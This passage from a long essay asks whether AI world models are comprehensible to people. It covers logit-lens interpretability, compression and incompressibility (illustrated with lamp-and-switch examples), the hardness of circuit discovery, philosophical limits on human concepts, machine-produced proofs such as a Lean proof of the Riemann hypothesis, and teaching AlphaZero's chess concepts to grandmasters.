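Anthropic invited this commentary and two others, and all three appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, wrote one of the others. The third is by Neel Nanda, the first author of the study of the modular addition network. It includes an independent replication of some of the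 findings on a model with published weights, which matters because outsiders can't inspect the weights of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has also released code for the lens.

### Concepts without a single word

The lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, using the model's activations just before each word. It found the full word "photosynthesis", and swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer too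 early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

Some readings make no sense even in the middle layers. The researchers don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise. They are also unsure whether the first third of the network has no reportable concepts or the lens can't read them there. If a model used a concept that no person had a word for, it might show up as a puzzling mixture of tokens, and researchers couldn't use the lens to distinguish it from noise.

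The lens finds words because it measures effects on words, so its success doesn't show that everything in the model's workspace can be expressed in words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may have a special role in language models because these models produce only text. They predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace. A network that controls a robot or forecasts the weather may produce no words, and then the lens would have no vocabulary for describing its world model.

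## Whether density or incompressibility is the real barrier

People may be able to understand a world model that isn't expressed in words once somebody finds a short rule for what it computes. Whether such a rule exists depends more on how regular the interactions between variables are than on how many variables interact.

### Two lamps with twenty switches

Mathematicians call the odd-number lamp's rule parity. No rule about twenty switches is denser, because flipping any one switch always changes the lamp. Parity joins far more variables than Halford's participants could handle, yet we can explain the lamp completely by saying that it is on exactly when an odd number of switches are on. We can also use the rule to answer what-if questions. For instance, if someone flips six switches at once, the lamp stays as it was.

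Suppose the builder of another lamp tossed a coin for each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible switch settings and wired in the results. This random lamp is slightly less dense, because for about half the settings of the first nineteen switches, the two coin tosses for the last switch came out the same, so flipping it makes no difference. But anyone who wants to know what the lamp does will almost certainly need the whole table of results.

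A counting argument shows why. The table is a string of 1,048,576 ones and zeros, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. There is one description of 0 bits, two of 1 bit, four of 2 bits and so on, so there are 2^(k+1) − 1 descriptions of k bits or fewer. Fewer than one in a thousand of the lamp's possible tables therefore has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the full listing, and fewer than one in 2^524,287 has a description at most half as long. Switching to another language doesn't help, because any language that shortens the descriptions of some tables has to lengthen others. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the same count to bound how many functions can have short explanations.

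An incompressible model can also be sparse. A telephone directory, for example, follows almost no rule, but each entry can be understood without the others. The random lamp is hard to understand because it is both dense and incompressible.

### Trading density for size

Running totals, which record whether the count so far is odd, make the odd-number lamp's graph sparse. Two-input gates can do the same for any yes/no function, but the same kind of counting argument shows that nearly every random lamp needs more than 30,000 of them. To describe a circuit, we can list which of the 16 possible two-input rules each gate follows (4 bits) and which two switches or other gates it reads. For a circuit with 30,000 gates, this takes about 34 bits per gate, or just over a million bits in total, which is too few to distinguish all the possible tables.

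This estimate counts the same circuit once for each order in which its gates can be listed. Correcting for that raises the figure to about 50,000. For most functions of n inputs, the number of gates needed grows like 2^n / n, a result that goes back to the information theorist Claude Shannon.

| Switches | Gates for the odd-number lamp | Gates for a typical random lamp (2^n / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 100 |
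| 20 | 19 | About 52,000 |
| 30 | 29 | About 36 million |
| 40 | 39 | About 27 billion |

So the random lamp also has a sparse graph, in which every gate depends directly on only two things, but the graph is no easier to understand than the table. If we can add variables freely, comprehension depends on how many we need and whether a person can understand each one. The running totals all mean the same thing, so a person has to learn it only once, whereas gate 31,207 of the random lamp probably has no meaning beyond the list of settings that turn it on.

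Using fewer kinds of parts can also make a model harder to read. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give an example from logic. The operation NAND, or "not both", can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other usual connectives. But "A or B" then becomes "(A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B)", and "A if and only if B" becomes a formula with twelve letters. The simpler vocabulary isn't worth the longer formulas in everyday reasoning, although for someone who studies logic, it is a real discovery that one operation is enough.

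### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

A trained network might have a short description despite its dense connections, or it might be incompressible. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the knowledge in capable networks is mostly incompressible. A network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code that people understand well. Training then produces millions of weights, and although people can inspect every weight, they can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

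Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of priority never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go, although people have long tried to write one in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that a player who had learned any small number of them would still improve a lot by learning the rest. They expect a system that can do many different things to be even harder to compress.

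Lillicrap and Kording's main reason is that much of the world is irregular. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No short rule generates these facts, and people know about roughly 30,000 categories of objects. They add that, when they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

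The balloon example supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A world model full of such facts would be too long for anyone to learn, but each fact could be understood separately, like an entry in a telephone directory. A person can understand that clowns hold balloons without knowing anything about hammers. Go is a more serious problem because the value of a move can depend on stones all over the board, so even a complete list of rules for evaluating moves might not split into entries that make sense separately.

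Short descriptions may also exist that nobody has found. The modular addition network looked unreadable until researchers noticed that it was adding angles. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and suggest that researchers also look for ways to prove this impossible.

In the meantime, they suggest studying how a network learns instead of what it has learned. The architecture, the learning rule and the objective fit into a few equations, and an engineer who knows them can build new networks and improve old ones. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that although code and mathematics specify the training process completely, theory predicts rather little about the resulting network. Researchers can predict that more computing power will tend to improve performance, or that a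 network retrained on new data will forget some of the old. To find out what a network has learned about balloons, they still have to examine the network or its training data.

A common reply to this kind of pessimism is that brains and networks may have summaries like those physicists use for a gas, whose behaviour they can predict from its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities without listing the state of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the comparison does not hold for complicated tasks. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, so an average leaves out little that matters. Each brain cell may be unique and may carry information from as far back as the animal's birth. And if a task depends on facts that have no short description, no short description of the brain can be enough to perform the task.

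This last point seems right, and it applies equally to artificial networks. But it rules out only short descriptions that could replace the whole system. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a rough model of how people move their eyes might make useful predictions. A person who wants to know why a network refused a request doesn't need a description that reproduces the network's other abilities.

### When a short description gives no understanding

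Some researchers go further and identify understanding with compression. Queloz and Beckmann quote the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression". In the usual formula, a model M compresses data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

L is a length in bits, and L(D | M) is the length of what the model leaves unexplained. Suppose a one-line rule correctly predicts 90% of the rows in a lamp's table. Recording where the rule goes wrong takes about 492,000 bits, so the rule and its exceptions together take less than half the space of the table. L(D | M) is zero for the odd-number lamp, but for nearly every random lamp no model saves more than a few bits.

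Queloz and Beckmann think compression usually accompanies understanding but is not the same thing. Johannes Kepler used patterns in the planets' motion to compress Tycho Brahe's records of them into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but because shorthand uses patterns in the notation, that would not have helped anyone predict the position of Venus.

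Even a description of the right patterns may give little understanding if using it takes too much calculation. In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, entirely on games against itself. If the computers carry out every step in a fixed order and the training code generates its random numbers from a short seed, then the code, the seed and the rules of Go determine all of the program's millions of weights. The network therefore has a fairly short description, which makes it compressible in the technical sense, but nobody could use that description to explain a move without repeating the whole training run.

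A third lamp shows the same problem on a small scale. Suppose its circuit encrypts the positions of the twenty switches with a standard cipher and a fixed key, then lights the lamp if the last digit of the result is 1. The program fits on a few pages, but without the key its table looks just like the random lamp's. Someone with the key can work out any row, but they have to redo the whole calculation to tell whether flipping a switch will change the lamp.

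*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as "computational irreducibility", the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can know without simulating it. Wolfram notes that even simple laws can produce such processes, and Lawrence and colleagues suspect that many biological systems have this property. They also describe the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. By this standard, someone who knows the odd-number lamp's rule understands it, but having the encrypted lamp's code is not enough.

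By this standard, compression alone is a poor test of whether a world model is comprehensible, because a short model can still give people no way to anticipate its behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding consists of a few clear principles partly because people have to demonstrate it to others and teach it. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to reach "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to follow.

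### What Rao's theorems prove

Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, its Kolmogorov complexity. He proves in his "complexity gap" theorem that any explanation significantly shorter than this must differ from the model on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would compute the same function with a program shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

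The theorem is correct, but it is nearly true by definition and easy to overinterpret. It compares the length of the explanation with the length of the model's shortest program, not with the number of weights. A network with a billion weights that computed parity would have a perfect one-line explanation. To apply the theorem to a trained network, we would need to know that the network had no short program. Finding a short description would show that the network is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

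Rao also claims that for nearly all random functions, every explanation noticeably shorter than the full table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation of the random lamp could store 60% of the rows, guess the rest, and get only about 20% of all rows wrong. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or 189,000 bits for the random lamp. That is far more than anyone could memorise, so the weaker result still shows that random functions have no good short explanation. But a random function has no pattern to learn, so a network that generalises to new inputs can't be computing one.

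Other results concern smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. Rao approximates such a function by dividing the range of each input into small intervals and storing one value for each combination of intervals. With 10 intervals per input, 2 inputs need 100 values and 20 inputs need 10^20. He argues that this is why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But these counts apply only to his method of approximation. For example, the sum of 20 numbers is a smooth function of 20 inputs that can be explained in one line.

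### Searching for a small circuit

Even if a network contains a small, readable circuit, researchers still have to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is for multilayer perceptrons. In one version, we start with a network, an input and a number u, and have to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. Trying every possible circuit is infeasible even when u is small, since there are about 2 × 10^27 ways to choose 12 neurons out of 1,000.

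Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the networks grow. Most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard when limited to shallow networks, and for many versions it is also hard to find a circuit that is guaranteed to be close to the best one.

These worst-case proofs rule out a fast method that works on every network, including networks designed to be difficult. Such networks can exist because a multilayer perceptron can encode a very hard logic puzzle. *Hard to Explain* (2024) notes that it can imitate any circuit of logic gates without being enormously larger than the circuit. Sudoku with grids of any size is also NP-hard, but people routinely solve the ones in newspapers. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that little is known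 about which interpretability problems arise in practice. They also think the failures of existing circuit-finding tools suggest that the difficulty is real. They may be right, but a circuit that is hard to find need not be hard to understand once found.

The difficulty also depends on how small the circuit has to be. Adolfi and colleagues describe "quasi-minimal" circuits, which reproduce the network's behaviour and contain at least one neuron that can't be removed, but may also contain unnecessary ones. Such circuits are easy to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives several methods that trade speed against how thoroughly they remove unnecessary components. In a network of 1,000 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit after about 10 checks. Trying to remove each component once takes 1,000 checks, and repeating this until no single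 component can be removed takes at most about a million. Each check can be slow, because it may require a proof that the circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs. Even so, Hadad and colleagues obtained circuits with such proofs for standard image-recognition networks.

A circuit can still be larger than necessary even when removing any single part would break it. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is on when an odd number of its parts are on. Three of the parts carry the values x₂, x₁ and x₁. Together they produce x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single part. A researcher who stopped at the three-part circuit would have a faithful explanation that made the network look more complicated than it is.

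In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue that dense networks are generally not explainable because they have too many possible circuits. Their example network has 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output, which makes 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 = 336 connections. Each connection can be in or out of a subgraph, so there are 2^336, or about 1.4 × 10^101, possible subgraphs. They conclude that meaningful parts would be impossible to find in practice, even if they exist.

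But a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. A hundred books can be arranged in about 10^158 orders, yet a librarian can alphabetise them in an hour. Trying to delete each of the 336 connections once takes 336 checks. Researchers explained the modular addition network even though it had vastly more subgraphs. However, its useful variables were combinations of many neurons, which a search that only deletes connections would not have revealed directly. The number of subgraphs can therefore also understate the difficulty, because the right variables may not correspond to any subgraph.

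Merry and colleagues say their test for explainability is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be explainable. The test requires a verified explanation of every part and of how the parts combine. They applied it successfully to a model of heart disease risk used in New Zealand. The model has 12 predictors and 3 interactions, and they explained it by sorting the predictors into four groups.

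They also discuss a model that adds up 10,000 weighted inputs. Each weight is easy to explain, and so is the addition, but most people still get no useful picture of the whole. If the inputs fall into natural groups, such as blood tests and medications, people can study the model one group at a time. Otherwise, the model may be too long to understand as a whole, even though its inputs don't interact.

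### How much accuracy an approximation gives up

Explanations don't have to be perfect. For a random table, information theory gives the shortest explanation that gets a share e of the rows wrong. It takes about 1 − H(e) bits per row, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For the random lamp, this gives:

| Rows right | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | About 30,000 bits |
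| 75% | About 198,000 bits |
| 90% | About 557,000 bits |
| 99% | About 964,000 bits |
| 100% | 1,048,576 bits |

Accepting errors in 10% of rows cuts the length almost in half but still leaves over half a million bits. An explanation short enough to read would be barely more accurate than guessing.

Parity is easy to explain exactly but hard to approximate with fewer variables. Someone who ignores one switch of the odd-number lamp will be right only half the time. A lamp that lights when at least 11 of its 20 switches are on also depends on every switch, but someone who ignores one can still be right 91% of the time, because one switch rarely decides the outcome. So a long tail of weak causes, as in genetics, reduces an approximation's accuracy much less than a few strong interactions that people can't split up.

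Trained networks probably contain some of each. Even small attribution graphs were much more complete than a random function would allow, but each one covers a single prompt. Rao proves that an explanation of a small region can be much simpler than an explanation of every input. Even the random lamp has only eight rows in its table if seventeen of its switches are fixed. Good explanations of many single cases therefore don't imply that a good explanation of the whole model exists.

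Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on where the errors are. If they are scattered over unimportant cases, a short explanation may tell people nearly everything they want to know. But Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by testing a sample of inputs could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to those inputs. Merry and colleagues warn against claiming to have explained, say, 90% of a model, because it is hard to know in advance which parts are most important to explain.

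Suppose someone secretly changes the odd-number lamp so that it gives the wrong result for one particular setting of the switches. The new lamp is still dense, and an accurate description of it is only about 20 bits longer, so it is still compressible and easy to understand once a person knows the exception. The old explanation is right on 99.9999% of settings, but the exception might be the only thing anyone needed to know about the lamp. Someone who tested settings at random would need about half a million tries on average to find it.

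## Whether new concepts and tools can extend human comprehension

A person can learn the altered lamp's exception from one sentence because they already know what switches and odd numbers are. But a network's world model may use concepts that nobody has yet, and philosophers disagree about whether people could always acquire them.

### Closed minds and universal explainers

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that every kind of mind can form only some concepts. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A monkey can see a lamp light up but presumably could never form the concept of an electron. McGinn thinks human minds have limits too, since brains evolved like other organs. A property beyond those limits would still be real, and other minds might understand it.

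His main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, then argues that we can't form the concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain that produces them, and perception shows us the brain only as a physical thing in space. We form theoretical concepts, such as that of a molecule, to explain what we perceive, so he expects those to leave out consciousness too. Even if he is right, his argument depends on features peculiar to consciousness, so it gives little reason to think that we can't grasp the concepts a network uses to predict traffic or disease.

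The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He argues that another mind could understand more than we do only by having more speed or memory, and that we can make up for both with machines. He thinks that anyone who insists on a difference in kind is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to appealing to the supernatural.

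That comparison seems unfair to McGinn, because he thinks the missing explanation exists. Deutsch would probably answer that we could imitate, step by step, any mind that had it. So they disagree mainly about whether imitating a mind's calculations would give us its understanding.

### Carrying out a computation without understanding it

A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation that a computer can. For a language model with a billion weights, predicting one token takes about a billion multiplications. At one per second without sleep, that would take about 32 years. The person would then have the model's predicted token, but might not know what any of the numbers stood for, or even that the calculation was about language.

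The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols so well that their answers pass for a native speaker's. A common reply is that the person, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. That may be true, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to understand a network. Even if a person and a laptop running the network together understood it, the person might still be unable to answer a what-if question once the laptop was off.

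Deutsch therefore also has to assume that people can find the ideas that make a calculation intelligible. The history of science gives him some support. Evolution didn't limit us to the concepts our ancestors needed to survive, since we have learned to understand atoms and curved space. But a mind that could never understand some properties could have an equally impressive history, so long as its successes all concerned properties it could understand. McGinn has a similar problem, because nobody can tell a concept that people will never form from one that they haven't formed yet.

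### Proofs that nobody can survey

People have used long computer proofs to check results without grasping them. One such result is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by considering the smallest map that would need five colours. They showed that such a map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of well over a thousand. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample, so no such map exists. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and no person could repeat it by hand.

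The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he thought, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read it from beginning to end and see that it was right. Anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has to depend partly on evidence that computers are reliable, as a physicist depends on instruments.

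Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write out, and assures everyone he has checked them. He has never been wrong, so the other Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has much the same form, except that we have better grounds for trusting computers.

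Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability affects whether we can tell that something is a proof, and isn't part of what a proof is. This seems right, and it suggests that we can make a proof easier to trust without understanding more of it. In 1997 a team led by Neil Robertson published a simpler version with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a general-purpose proof checker to verify the entire theorem, so people had to trust only the checker and not the original programs. The theorem is now hardly in doubt, but the explanation for it is still a strategy that people understand well, followed by hundreds of cases that they don't go through. Nobody knows whether a shorter explanation exists.

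### The mathematics OpenAI published in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after attempting about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 problems, and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of them. For 42%, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's small kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have rewritten the kernel in several languages, since different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

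The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking therefore still requires a person to understand the statement, but not the proof. Many of the other manuscripts had no such check. OpenAI withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

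Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, complained in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI's release of AI-generated math manuscripts was disorganised and hard to read. He argued that what matters is new understanding, and that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems only as a stand-in for it. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

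Mathematicians have nevertheless understood some of it quickly. One of the most important results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. Those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In a 199-page paper, the model proved the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Half a page can be enough only for readers who already know the methods. The paper's stated contribution was making two existing methods compatible, so very little of its 199 pages was new to those readers.

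People have also improved on machine-written mathematics. Earlier in 2026, an AI model solved a well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and that others used related techniques on other problems within days. People usually need to understand a result, not just check it, to improve or extend it in this way.

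### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

A more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for people to read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

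Alpöge said he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, disagrees. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written as Persiflage (2026), he argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book that everyone can now try to read, and concludes that work on the Riemann Hypothesis can now begin.

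A commenter on Calegari's post objects that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, although mathematicians accept it. About a hundred authors wrote that proof's thousands of pages by hand, though, so at least one person understood each part when it was written. Alpöge's code may have contained parts that no person had understood.

Alpöge admitted that the proof's code was "full of garbage", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, and on 25 November another team at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude. One has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original, and the other, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that even the shortened code is very different from an argument written for mathematicians.

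Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. In a simple case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0. Knowing this idea helps a reader see what to look for in the details. Rubinstein's longer account had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other expositions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and no independent person had fully reviewed either by the end of the month.

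International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said no human yet fully understands the proof and called its origin "slightly unsatisfying". Among the things a reader misses is the "penumbra", Terence Tao's term for the knowledge that surrounds a proof written by a person. That person has tried approaches that failed and knows which steps are important, and this affects how they write.

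A proof of any length is sparse in the sense that each step follows from a few earlier ones by a known rule. A checker needs only those few steps at a time, but a person who wants to understand the proof needs a small number of larger ideas that organise the rest. People seem to be finding such ideas in the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises comments to Quanta by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is therefore good evidence that people can learn to follow a machine's unfamiliar combination of human concepts, but it doesn't test whether they could follow concepts that no human had.

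### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe that harder case by comparing the concepts a machine uses with those a person has. The person will lack some of the machine's concepts but may be able to learn many of them from a good explanation. "Alien concepts" are those that matter to the machine's computation but can't be effectively translated into terms a person understands. If a network relied on many alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability would largely fail.

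Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, networks do not rely on many alien concepts. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. Both forms allow people to use notes, tools, concise explanations and as much time as they need, but apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this idea from Deutsch. They hope that minds of the same class can explain one another, just as general-purpose computers can simulate one another.

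They leave both defining such a class and arguing that the conjecture is true to future work. If the class were defined to contain only systems that people can understand, the strong form would be true by definition and uninformative about actual networks. The weak form also needs a measure of "most", and a simple percentage could hide the exception that matters, as with the altered lamp.

The definition of an alien concept is also hard to apply in practice. Researchers can show that a concept is not alien by teaching it to someone, but a single failure to teach it doesn't show that it is alien, because the teaching may have been poor.

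### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this kind of teaching in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025). They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its training included no human games, so its play wouldn't necessarily follow human ideas.

To find a concept, the researchers compared pairs of continuations from the same position, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rated lower. They then searched the network's activations for a direction along which the preferred continuations scored higher, using as few components of the activations as possible. Each direction was a candidate concept. They represented each unnamed candidate by the positions that expressed it most strongly.

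To filter out candidate concepts that couldn't be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions involving the same concept. To filter out concepts that weren't new, they checked whether each one was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's own games than on games between people.

Four grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions without help. Next they studied those positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the original ones.

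This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four people. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that studied other strong moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. A larger study could randomly assign players to learn either AlphaZero's concepts or ordinary advanced lessons, then test both groups on the same new positions.

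The result is also limited because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, which probably removed many that people would find hardest. So the study suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge beyond ordinary human play, but it doesn't indicate how much.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They saw moves and continuations without a stated rule, so they may have gained only the intuition that Bengio assigns to System 1. A player with this intuition might be unable to say what would change if a pawn were one square further forward. To test for fuller understanding, researchers could ask the players to construct new examples of a concept, or to predict which small changes to a position would make the concept stop applying.

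### Whether good predictors share concepts

John Wentworth, who argued that a sparse graph still needs labels, has also given a reason to expect few alien concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed in 2021, the world itself favours certain summaries, and a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same ones if they predict well. The summary Λ of a system with parts X₁ to Xₙ should make the parts independent of one another:

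P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

It should also be possible to work out the summary from fairly few of the parts. Suppose each of the 100 lawns that depend only on the weather is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise, and the probability of rain is 0.5. Someone who finds that eight of ten lawns are wet can infer rain with odds of 9⁶, or about 530,000, to 1. Someone else who looks at ten different lawns will almost certainly reach the same conclusion. Once they know that it rained, they can learn nothing more about one lawn by looking at another. Both observers therefore have reason to form the concept of rain, even though they looked at different lawns.

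This argument is persuasive for concepts that leave traces in many places, like temperature or the species of a tree. It fails for the lamp that lights when an odd number of its twenty switches are on. If coin tosses set the switches, an observer who sees any ten of them learns nothing about the other ten or about the lamp, so two observers have no shared summary to find. The argument is therefore weakest for irregular joint interactions, which are also the ones people find hardest to split into parts.

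The experimental evidence is mixed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that the network had developed representations of many human chess concepts by playing only against itself. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) showed that image classifiers also use patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures very slightly, so that a dog still looked like a dog to a person but a network classified it as a cat, and labelled each picture with the network's answer. A new network trained only on these pictures and their apparently wrong labels classified ordinary pictures much better than chance, so the unnoticed patterns must carry information about cats and dogs. Predictors with different senses may share the concept of a dog but rely on different evidence for it.

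In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis builds on Wentworth's idea and proposes producing a world model that people can read from the start. Ruthenis suggests compressing a large and varied dataset as far as possible into a language people already know, such as Python. A compressor saves space by storing shared information only once, so it should discover the summaries that parts of the data have in common. Bengio's Scientist AI also favours short theories, but Ruthenis hopes to write down the whole world model this way.

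The compressor might produce a more efficient language than Python. Ruthenis expects it to define that language in Python through a chain of steps, each simple for someone who has followed the previous ones. An opaque neural network would make the definition long, because it would have to include every weight. With the chain of steps, people could trace the terms in any part of the model back to ones they know. Ruthenis compares the work to understanding a huge program while learning new physics from a textbook.

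Ruthenis answers the objection that advanced world models are inevitably messy by arguing that each of us already understands a detailed world model, our own. We do this by chunking, and Ruthenis concludes that the universe must allow chunked descriptions. Both steps seem hasty. People can't explain how they recognise a face, so they understand only part of their own world models, although Ruthenis thinks the readable part would be enough. Herbert Simon also noted that the world may seem to divide neatly into parts because we overlook whatever doesn't.

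A short chain of definitions can also be hard to follow. Programmers who play code golf, competing to write the shortest possible code, often struggle to read their own code later. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and hopes that practical adjustments will limit it. When writing the proposal, Ruthenis considered the theory of learning abstractions well developed but had only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into suitable samples, so no one can yet test the proposal on an actual world model.

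### Explanations from AI systems

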